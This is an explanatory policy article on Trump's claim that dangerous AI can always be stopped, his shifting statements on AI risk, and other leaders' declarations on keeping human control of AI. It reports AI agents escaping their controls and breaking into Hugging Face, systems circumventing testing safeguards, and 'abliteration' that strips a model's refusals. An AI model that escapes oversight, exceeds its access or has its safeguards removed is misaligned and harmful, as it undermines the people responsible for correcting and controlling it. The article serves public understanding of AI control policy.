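# Heads of government on AI risk, and the argument that there will always be a way to stop dangerous systems

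## What did President Trump say, and what was he asked?

On 2 September 2026, US President Donald Trump gave an interview to Bev Turner of the British television channel GB News. Towards the end, she asked him about artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the worst case, in which machines turn against humanity. Trump answered that it would be fine because there would always be something to stop them.

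AI companies now sell software that writes programs, does research and acts on the internet with little supervision. Some of the people who build it fear that humans could lose control of it. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) attributes this concern to people both inside and outside the industry. Governments have to decide whether and how to respond. Trump's answer was short and offhand, but the thought behind it, that technologies cause trouble, somebody works out a fix and life goes on, is recognisable and not silly.

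### The exchange

The full interview lasted thirty-six minutes, about four and a half of them on AI, according to the timed transcript in Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026). The rest was mostly about immigration, North Sea oil, Iran, Ukraine and the royal family. Early coverage also focused on other subjects. Washington Examiner's *Trump warns of 'disaster' in Britain*, which places the interview on the Thursday edition of GB News's "The Late Show Live", led with Trump's claim that Britain was at a "tipping point". So Trump made the AI remark in passing, and nobody presented it as policy.

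Turner attributed the concern to what "some people say": in the worst case, the robots or the machinery, which think for themselves, could turn against humanity. She then asked, "do we have the guardrails?"

"It's going to be fine," Trump replied. "We'll always have something to stop them, right?" He went on, "We'll have a little gear." His next sentences are fragmented, but he seems to be acting out a person who takes a dislike to a particular robot and stops it. He added that robots were going to be big and that people would end up doing much better because of them.

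Trump did not explain what the "little gear" is. It could be a part inside the robot or a gadget in the owner's hand. Some press versions of the quotation include a "boom" after the gear that is not in the transcript, and they order the broken phrases differently, but these differences don't change the substance of what he said.

Trump immediately went on to say that AI was no different from television, which people had predicted would end the movies, or radio, which was supposed to end something else. He said people should "think more positively" and, in the same sentence, returned to the jobs that AI is creating. Turner did not press him on control, and the subject did not come up again. Her next question was whether the money from AI was flowing upwards to a few people.

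In the few minutes before the guardrails question, Turner opened the topic by calling AI the fourth industrial revolution, after steam, electricity and computers, and asked Trump whether he was concerned about the future with it. His whole reply was "No." She then asked about jobs, and he said there were "some negatives", "but that'll be straightened out." When she cited estimates that AI would take millions of jobs, he said it would create millions, because people have to make the computers: "It's going to always start with us."

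He said both of those lines about employment, though they would also fit his answer about dangerous machines. The second is a reason to expect new work and has no bearing on whether people can control what they have made. He came closest to expressing a doubt of his own when he talked about war. He said AI would help militaries and that he did not know whether that was good or bad, though he thought it would at least keep them from making stupid mistakes.

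Trump had made these points before. In February he told NBC that AI would bring "tremendous good" and "probably some bad too". Axios' *From immigration to AI, 5 takeaways from Trump's NBC interview* (2026) reports that he answered a question about lost jobs with a similar comparison, to the internet and robots.

### Guardrails, off switches and the other terms

Turner asked about guardrails, and Trump answered about an off switch. Politicians use *guardrails* to mean rules or technical limits meant to keep AI from causing harm, such as a law that requires a company to test its system before release, or training that makes the system refuse to help with a weapon. An *off switch*, which the press and politicians often call a "kill switch", is any technical or legal means of halting an AI system. Guardrails apply before anything goes wrong, while an off switch stops a system that is already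 running, so a country could have many of one and very few of the other.

Limited off switches already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator stop a single request, one AI agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the agent would need to continue.

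An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions. For example, an agent can book a flight on an airline's site, while a plain chatbot only replies with a list of flights. The agent's model, a trained program, determines the next step, and ordinary software carries it out. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier this year may look ordinary the next. Most of the serious worry is about frontier models working as agents, including models that nobody has built yet.

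People worry about *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that is acting against their wishes. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, used the phrase a week after the GB News interview. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor also notes that Christiano had long believed the technology would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. The word "irreversible" bears most directly on Trump's answer, because an off switch doesn't help if the harm has already made it unavailable.

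The difference between a head of government and a head of state also matters for comparing Trump with other leaders. A *head of government* leads a country's executive, which runs the ministries and agencies and proposes new laws. A *head of state* represents the country and may have little or no say in running it. In Britain, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, is head of government and King Charles is head of state. Both men came up in the interview. Finland has a prime minister as head of government and a president as head of state. The American president holds both roles, so when Trump says that "we" will have something to stop the machines, he could order his government to build it.

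### Robots and software

Trump's answer was about robots, which Turner had brought into the GB News conversation. About twelve days later, in a call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, Trump again promised that robots would not take over, as Nair (2026) reports in *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*.

Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the image of a robot. A robot is in one place, so its owner can see what it is doing and, if they do not like it, walk over and switch it off while the other robots carry on as before. If that were the danger, "a little gear" would be a fairly sensible reply. Factories fit emergency stop buttons to their machines for much the same reason.

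The researchers who raised the alarm that month were worried about software rather than robots. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, to warn that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed in public and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reason, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users actually want. *Superintelligence* means AI that far outdoes people at nearly every kind of thinking. The system Hubinger has in mind can run in many places at once and copy itself, and it might predict what its operators will try better than they can.

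These judgements come from people who work on the problem. They could be wrong about the odds, but a reply to them has to address software.

### What he claimed and what he left open

Taken literally, Trump's claim is that a means of stopping dangerous machines will always exist. That is a strong claim, but it doesn't cover several other things on which safety would depend.

It is unclear who "we" refers to. The owner of a household robot, the company that runs a frontier model and the United States government could each hold an off switch, but they have different reasons to use it or to hesitate. A company that halts its best product, for example, loses money and perhaps its lead. Trump came closer to naming who would hold the switch in mid-September, when he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president and that the government already has great criminal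 and regulatory power over the companies, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). That power covers American companies, but it is less clear what it would do about a foreign laboratory's model, or one that anybody can download and run on their own machines.

Axios says there is no red button for shutting off AI. A company can turn off individual servers, but a very powerful AI system runs across many computers, so it can't be shut off at a single point. Researchers also do not yet know whether people could stop a system that was built to evade them. The robot in Trump's example does not try to avoid being stopped.

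The last issue is timing, since somebody has to notice that a system is misbehaving, believe it, and act before the damage is done. When AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, there was already a way to switch them off. OpenAI has since said that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which implies that a usable warning was available and the earlier arrangements did not deliver it.

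Elsewhere in the same interview, Trump showed that he understands that some dangers have to be dealt with before they arrive, because afterwards is too late. He defended the American bombing of Iran by saying that Iran had been "two weeks, maybe four weeks away" from a nuclear weapon and would have used it. Asked about the threat from political extremists, he said, "I take care of them before they become a problem." On AI, however, he relied on a remedy that nobody has yet shown him. Nothing in Roll Call's transcript suggests that he saw AI as a similar case. He may well have thought the danger too far-fetched to need the same treatment, but that isn't the defence he gave.

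### First reactions

The remark got more attention about a week later, after Coxon's resignation had put AI and extinction in the headlines. Axios gave it the most generous reading, presenting the "little gear" in an article on kill switches as a hint at the technology that the companies were trying to build. It may have been, but Trump named no company, product or programme. Axios also conceded at the end of the article that it will not be easy to make an off switch that AI cannot defeat.

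David Pakman, a liberal commentator, says in Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026) that Trump "might not know anything about AI" and that his answer would be funny if the subject were robot vacuum cleaners. He contrasts the answer with AI companies' own requests for independent evaluations and stronger safeguards, though he allows that those requests could be self-serving. Pakman is not a neutral judge of Trump, but his vacuum cleaner comparison is fair because it shows the weakness of picturing AI as a single robot.

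Trump could still be right that others will find a way to control AI, even if he knows little about how it works. Few passengers could explain how an aircraft's safety systems work, yet they are right to board. If his confidence is justified, it is because of how societies deal with dangerous technology in general, which neither Axios nor Pakman discussed.

The *remedy argument* is that societies reliably build remedies once they notice a problem, so advanced AI will stay under control. Trump stated the conclusion, with his "always", and made the comparison with television and radio, but he did not state the general rule that connects the two. He came closest when he said "That'll be straightened out", but he was talking about jobs.

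The comparison also supports a slightly different point from the conclusion. On Trump's telling, the prediction that television would put the movies out of business was wrong, and nobody had to switch television off to save them. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of disaster, but it doesn't give us reason to think that if one of them turned out to be right, somebody could stop what was happening and would do so early enough.

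## How did Trump's account of AI danger change from 2024 to late 2026?

In February 2024 Trump said that AI was so dangerous because there was no real solution to it. He later endorsed a kill switch. Two and a half years after his first remark, he told GB News nearly the opposite, and in the following weeks he called the danger a hoax and then said that he didn't mind guardrails. Some of these statements are more consistent than they first appear, but others contradict each other.

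### 2024: "no real solution"

In 2024, while out of office and running for president, Trump told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because "there's no real solution." He raised it as "the other thing" after warning about a central bank digital currency. The Washington Times (2024) also quotes him as wanting something done about AI fast.

The danger Trump described was faked video. He had seen a clip in which a fake version of him gave a speech promoting a product, and he could not tell it from a real one. He called this a tremendous problem for security. His examples did not include machines that escape human control.

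In June he took the same worry further on Logan Paul's podcast, and his reasoning about AI risk was better than anything he told GB News. The Center for AI Policy's *Memo* (2024) recounts his example of a fake video that shows a president announcing a nuclear strike. The targeted government has about twelve minutes before the missiles would land, which may be too little time to check whether the video is real. It might fire back at an attack that never happened, starting a war before anyone could prove the video was fake.

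### 2025: the race

After returning to office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight. He did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than sixteen months later, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. That September, Trump hosted a dinner for technology executives and told them they were "leading a revolution in business and in genius" and that his government was making it "very easy" for them to get electric capacity, according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025).

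In April 2026, Trump told Bartiromo that the United States led in AI because he had let the companies build their own power plants, and "we're beating China on that." Faked video still existed, but he had started talking about AI as something America had to have first.

### April 2026: "There should be"

Trump endorsed a kill switch in his April interview with Bartiromo. She told him that the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called an emergency meeting with the big banks about a new Anthropic model, because criminals might use it to break into banks faster than the banks could respond. When she asked whether that was a systemic threat, Trump said, "Not systemic, we'll work it out." He said AI was mostly good, but "like everything else, we have to be careful with it," and then talked for some time about the cost of the Federal Reserve's building.

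When Bartiromo returned to AI, Trump agreed that in the worst case it could "probably" undermine confidence in the banking system, though he thought it might also make banks safer. She asked whether government should have some safeguards and whether there should be a kill switch for some AI agents. In Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), which gives the whole exchange, he begins his reply with "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI" and spends the rest of it on China, power plants and how big AI will be.

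Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026) quoted the first three words as a complete sentence. The next day the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, welcomed them in *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In it, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, calls Trump "exactly right" and argues for shutdown mechanisms in AI chips. Trump did say yes to a plain question, but he then changed the subject and had not mentioned chips.

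Over the summer he returned to talking about jobs and the AI race with China. The New Republic's *Try to Make Any Sense of This Trump Answer* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked him in May what he would tell families who were scared of AI, he answered that it "has been amazing" and that more people were in work. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*, he tells his former attorney Michael Cohen that America is ahead "by a lot".

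### September 2026: the hoax

In July, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

Trump's first response was fairly mild. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September he warned against a slowdown and said "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen, but he was not against some guardrails.

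The next day he published six posts on his Truth Social network. In one he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. In another he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots marching into cities, which he thought wilder than the claims about his links to Russia or the "Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

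That afternoon Trump phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump telling an audience of thousands of executives and investors that fears of a takeover were a hoax.

On 21 September he posted a similar message, writing that the people who had warned about climate change were now saying that AI would kill everyone, and that this was "more of a Hoax" than climate change had been. But he said his government would be careful, and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to", though he himself would "only encourage" AI. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) is hostile to him but quotes the post at length.

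At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump announced that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake, but it's not fake." He also promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later he said that he and a group of company heads had signed an accord under which the firms would "self-police", with internal and external reviews, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

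### November 2026: "I don't mind guardrails"

On 3 November the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Five days later CBS broadcast an interview with Trump (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the dangers were manageable and he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, so long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he claimed had no such restrictions.

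Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a sign that Trump, who had preferred to let companies police themselves, had shifted somewhat. In Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), Xiao Qian, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that Trump spoke after the midterms, when the American public opposed data centres and was asking for more regulation. She added that it remained to be seen whether Washington would act.

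The election may well have affected his tone. But he had taken much the same position on 13 September, seven weeks before the election and one day before the hoax posts, so in November he seems to have returned to an earlier position rather than adopted a new one. The change was also limited. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

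### Four claims

Trump has made four different claims about the danger.

| Claim | When he made it |
|---|---|
| The danger is real and nobody has solved it | February and June 2024 |
| The danger is real, but people can stop it | April 2026, on the kill switch; 2 September 2026, on GB News |
| The danger is invented | 14 September 2026, in the posts and the call to Huang; 21 September 2026 |
| The danger is manageable if rules stay light | 13 September, 8 November and 19 November 2026 |

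A person can easily believe both that people can stop dangerous AI and that light rules are enough, since they might want a kill switch and little else. The two beliefs conflict only in the details, because a law requiring a shutdown mechanism in every AI chip, similar to what Aguirre has in mind, would be a fairly heavy rule. It is also consistent to say in 2024 that a problem has no solution and in 2026 that it has one if someone found the solution in between, but Trump has not said who did.

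The claim that the danger is a hoax conflicts with the claim that there should be a kill switch, because a kill switch is needed only if AI might become dangerous. The same conflict appears within the posts of 14 September, which describe the president as the only guardrail AI needs and so imply that there is a danger to guard against.

A person can consistently say that a takeover won't happen and that people would stop it if it did, just as many householders keep a fire extinguisher even though they think a fire is very unlikely. But a hoax is a deliberate deception, so calling the danger a hoax goes much further than saying that others are wrong about the odds, and it leaves no reason to prepare.

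A more promising explanation is that Trump was talking about different dangers. In 2024 he was worried about fakes, and in April 2026 Bartiromo asked about attacks on banks. The September posts were about robots and the end of humanity. He could consistently think that AI fraud and hacking are real, that the government needs a way to shut them down, and that machines taking over is a fantasy. This reading resolves most of the conflict, and it is probably how many of his supporters understand him.

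This distinction doesn't resolve everything. On 14 September Trump included "all other things bad" in the hoax, which taken literally covers the fraud and the hacking, though he may just have been exaggerating. The larger difficulty is that an account limited to criminals and marching robots leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The attackers were escaped AI models, so the attack was not the kind of crime that Bartiromo described, and it was also nowhere near the end of the world. Amodei extrapolated his forecast about the internet from this case.

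Of the four claims, only the claim that people can stop a real danger is the remedy argument. Calling the danger a hoax makes that argument unnecessary. It also undermines the argument, which assumes that societies will build the remedy once they notice the problem.

### How a supporter could make sense of it

The most coherent defence is that a president who is willing to act can step in when a company does something dangerous, so the country doesn't need standing rules. Trump's claim to have stopped Anthropic has some basis, since ABC News notes that the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. His reliance on the Justice Department reflects the same idea, as does an answer he gave *The New York Times* in January 2026. When asked whether anything could check his power on the world stage, he replied, "My own morality. My own mind," according to Senate Democrats'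 *Transcript* (2026). He was talking about foreign affairs, but he evidently thinks the restraint that counts is the president's judgement.

Trump would rather not have the rules as well because of competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote on 21 September. If that is right, a country that slows down for safety will face a rival's systems that it cannot switch off, so staying ahead is a kind of safety policy. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026), a piece on the conservative site Townhall, also emphasizes American leadership.

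The word "hoax" makes most sense as an expression of distrust. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". His adviser David Sacks talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks also told CBS that AI executives who can't control what they are building should "step aside", in a clip shared in *President Trump*, a post on a pro-Trump blog (sundance, 2026). On this reading, Trump is calling the campaign about AI danger a hoax, which is compatible with thinking that the technology needs watching and that a kill switch may be sensible.

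This position accounts for nearly everything Trump has said since April, but it has weak points. The constitution ends his term in January 2029, and a guardrail that consists of one man's strength and intelligence will end when he leaves office. On China, Xiao replies that Beijing already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with special rules for agents and for AI that imitates people. She was speaking to a Communist Party newspaper and is hardly neutral, but the rules do exist, though how strictly officials enforce them is a separate question.

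Trump's distrust of the companies is the hardest part to reconcile with what he has done. Someone who thinks AI executives are putting on an act has little reason to let them police themselves, even with some outside reviews. The question about bankruptcy also weakens his case, because people who ask for something that would ruin them are more likely to mean it than people who ask for a favour. AP's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026) reports Vice President Vance's suspicion that the companies' request is a "Trojan horse", which makes more sense if regulation would help them.

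### The critics' explanation

Critics think Trump is improvising. Novak (2026), in *Trump Says He's Changing Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence' on Government Documents*, writes that AI is something Trump "clearly doesn't understand in any meaningful way", but that he does understand that AI investment is holding up the stock market.

The renaming is good evidence for this view. Trump put the new name to a vote on social media on three consecutive days. "Superior Intelligence" won the first two votes, so on the third day he added "Super Intelligence" as an option, and it won. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for the technology that the warnings are about. Trump can consistently say that the technology is real and the takeover is not. But if he had thought hard about why superintelligence was nothing to fear, he probably would not have picked the name by poll.

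His answers also vary with the occasion. He tends to agree that there should be safeguards when an interviewer asks about them, while his flat denials come in his own posts or in front of friendly crowds. Basu offers a more personal explanation, that Trump now sees the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to take it from him. Basu also calls him an accelerationist (someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible) "from the start", which is a fair description of his presidency but overlooks what he said in 2024.

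Improvisation can't be the whole explanation either, because since January 2025 Trump has consistently held that nothing should slow American AI down. In April he said yes to a kill switch, then immediately boasted about leading. On 21 September he promised to be careful but also promised only to encourage AI, and both of his November remarks followed the same pattern. He seems to improvise about how dangerous AI is, but his view of what to do about it has hardly changed.

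### What his words can settle

Trump's public statements show that the four claims, taken at face value, are inconsistent, that he moved between them within days, and that policy did not change with them. Anyone who quotes a single remark as his position, whether about the kill switch or the hoax, is therefore picking one of several conflicting claims.

Trump's public statements can't show what he believes. He may think human extinction from AI is nonsense, or a remote possibility that is bad for business to discuss. He saw Altman privately in Dallas in the week before the hoax posts, and what he said there might be more informative than anything on Truth Social.

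On the supporter's reading, the safeguard is a president who steps in when he has to. That president should be able to say what an AI system would have to do before he stepped in, and Trump has not yet said. "If we have to" could mean at the first warning sign or after the damage is done, and Trump himself saw in the case of the fake missile video how much that timing matters.

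## What have other national leaders said about keeping control of AI?

Most of the leaders who spoke about control of AI in the autumn of 2026 sounded more worried than Trump. Between 21 September and 10 November, representatives of 24 countries signed at least one of two joint texts on the subject. Norway and Finland started the first, and France the second. But leaders have offered reassurance like Trump's before, and the best-known example comes from Barack Obama.

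### The history, 2016 to 2024

In 2016 President Obama guest-edited an issue of *WIRED*, for which he discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. The interview went online on 12 October, according to MIT News. Ito told him that a few people thought AI with general, human-like abilities was fairly likely within ten years. Ito himself thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could watch for them. Obama laughed and said "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord" to pull it out of the wall when they saw that this was about to happen.

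Obama was joking, but his remedy is more specific than Trump's "little gear". Someone has the job of standing near the switch and pulling the cord at the right moment. This works only if that person recognises the moment and pulling the cord stops the system. Obama did not seem very concerned about either condition. In the same interview he said he had told his national security team to worry less, for now, about machines taking over the world than about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

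Obama has since called for much more than a way to cut the power. In the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, he tells members of its leadership programmes that AI needs a "public regulatory structure" and that he has not yet seen an effective one. He also wants campaigners to take up safeguards for AI agents. But he is mostly worried about fakes, lost jobs and the power of a few rich companies, so he may not have changed his mind about an AI takeover.

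In a speech in London on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" this "right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. His reassurance was about odds and timing, and he did not promise that a fix would be found. He argued that the consequences would be serious enough for governments to prepare anyway, that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own models, and that Britain would set up an institute to test them.

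A week later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for "catastrophic harm". GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) notes that the United States and China both signed. Neither country signed the joint texts of 2026.

President Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden became much more concerned about AI after the two of them watched the latest "Mission: Impossible" film, in which the villain is an AI. GZERO attributes the remark to Biden himself. At the United Nations in September 2023, Biden said that people had to govern the technology and not let it govern them. His executive order that October required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results.

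Ursula von der Leyen went further than either man. She leads the European Union's executive, as president of the European Commission, rather than a country. In her annual address in September 2023, she read out a one-sentence warning, signed that May by AI company heads and scientists, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She said AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, and proposed an international panel of scientists to advise governments on it, like the one that reports on climate change.

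The last of these earlier statements is the narrowest, and the only one made jointly by the leaders of the two main AI powers. Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could promise this without any new technology because people already make that decision. The statement doesn't commit either country to anything about AI systems that act without permission.

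### The September call

In mid-September 2026, a few days after the public warning by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI with the arms industry. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview and reported that he was in close touch with his counterparts abroad.

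The comparison is good because nobody would answer a worried arms maker by saying that a solution will always turn up. But Norway can intervene at an arms factory within its borders, while the leading AI companies are abroad, which is largely why Støre needed help from other countries.

On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short text, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories first describe what AI could do for science and the economy, then say that capable systems have already been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They name no case, but the break-in at Hugging Face that July fits all three descriptions. They base their argument on incidents that have happened, and cite leading scientists and executives for the warning that development could outpace people's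 ability to manage the risks.

The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. Access matters because an evaluator who can only chat with a finished model may miss what its developer could find by looking inside it. "Mandatory", the strongest word in the call, implies that somebody will pass a law, although the signatories do not promise to pass one themselves.

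The demands on governments and regional organisations are milder. They should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust.

In their most ambitious proposal, the signatories ask United Nations member states to "explore creating" an international body that could set standards, make it possible to verify that others are keeping to them, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which the danger rises sharply, for example when a system can run its own research or break into well-defended networks. The signatories do not say what the thresholds should be or what the assembled states could do. In NTB's summary, as given in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen,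 2026), the body would summon states that cross the limits, which makes it sound more like a court. The official text refers to AI crossing the threshold, not states. The idea draws partly on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, though the signatories do not mention it.

### Who signed it

Reports give different numbers of signatories. The official launch list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and both Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo signed for Finland. The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also counts 22 leaders and 20 countries.

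Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries a day later. Another country may have signed by then, since the call was open to new signatures, or Stanciuc may have counted only the national names. The Future of Life Institute's figure of 22 countries seems to include all the names.

Fourteen of the signatories were heads of government, including Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Four, including Stubb, were presidents who share executive power with a prime minister. For Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, the foreign minister signed rather than the country's leader, which commits a government somewhat less visibly.

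Stanciuc names six large AI powers that had not signed the call for control of frontier models: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The companies with the most capable models are in the United States and China. Since neither government has joined, the call can't by itself bring any of those models under control, and the institution it proposes would have little to verify without those two countries.

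### The Paris call

Three of the six absent powers joined a different text seven weeks later. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and the signatories issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Macron wrote that day that AI was advancing very fast, that this involved "real risks" to collective security, and that developing the technology had to include anticipating and mastering its risks. He said the participants had committed to three priorities, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

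The declaration's list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The Canadian version lists a tenth, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil-society organisations, including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero.

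The wording also differs between the copies. The Canadian version refers to an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy also list "verification".

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Two other leading American developers did, accepting commitments that their government had not.

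In the most relevant of these commitments, developers promise to build in a fail-safe way to shut down any model "within their control", including one they are still training or using only in-house. This covers the period before release, when a company may be running a model that nobody outside has seen. The Hugging Face attackers were experimental models of that kind.

The words "within their control" limit the commitment. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but not a stolen copy or one the model has placed elsewhere. Nor can it shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. The developers acknowledge part of this problem in the next clause, which mentions the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards. One method they name is "abliteration", which edits a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses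 harmful requests. They promise no remedy, and add that the benefits of open-weight development are worth preserving.

Elsewhere the signatories name loss of control as one of the risks that a common testing framework should address. They promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments promise whistleblowers secure channels for reporting serious risks. The signatories also want rapid alerts about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other warning signs.

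Most of the declaration's firmer-sounding promises contain loopholes. The promise that developers will support independent evaluation is qualified twice, by "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and by "as appropriate". The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. They see value in "exploring whether" an international mechanism for sharing reports would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. The signatories have therefore not agreed how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop.

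### Burnham's proposal for a Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not signed the September call, but in the same week he said he wanted to broker a global agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported the same plan after the Paris meeting. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed in the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate on AI, including on security and international governance.

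Burnham set out the proposal in a speech on 30 November, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants a "Manchester Compact" from the G20 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

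His warning is more specific than the one in the September call. An AI system that improves itself could become much more capable between one government meeting and the next, and its overseers might no longer understand how it works. If the tipping point is near, a compact that leaders sign at a 2027 summit may come after it. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles before a dedicated British law, so for now the line in the sand is mostly a statement of intent.

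The advantage of the G20 is that Burnham would have all six of the absent powers in one meeting. Its members include the United States, China, India, France and Japan, as well as several signatories of the September call. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when he spoke at the United Nations in September. A text that he and Xi could both sign would probably be vaguer than either of the autumn calls.

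### Is the September call too weak?

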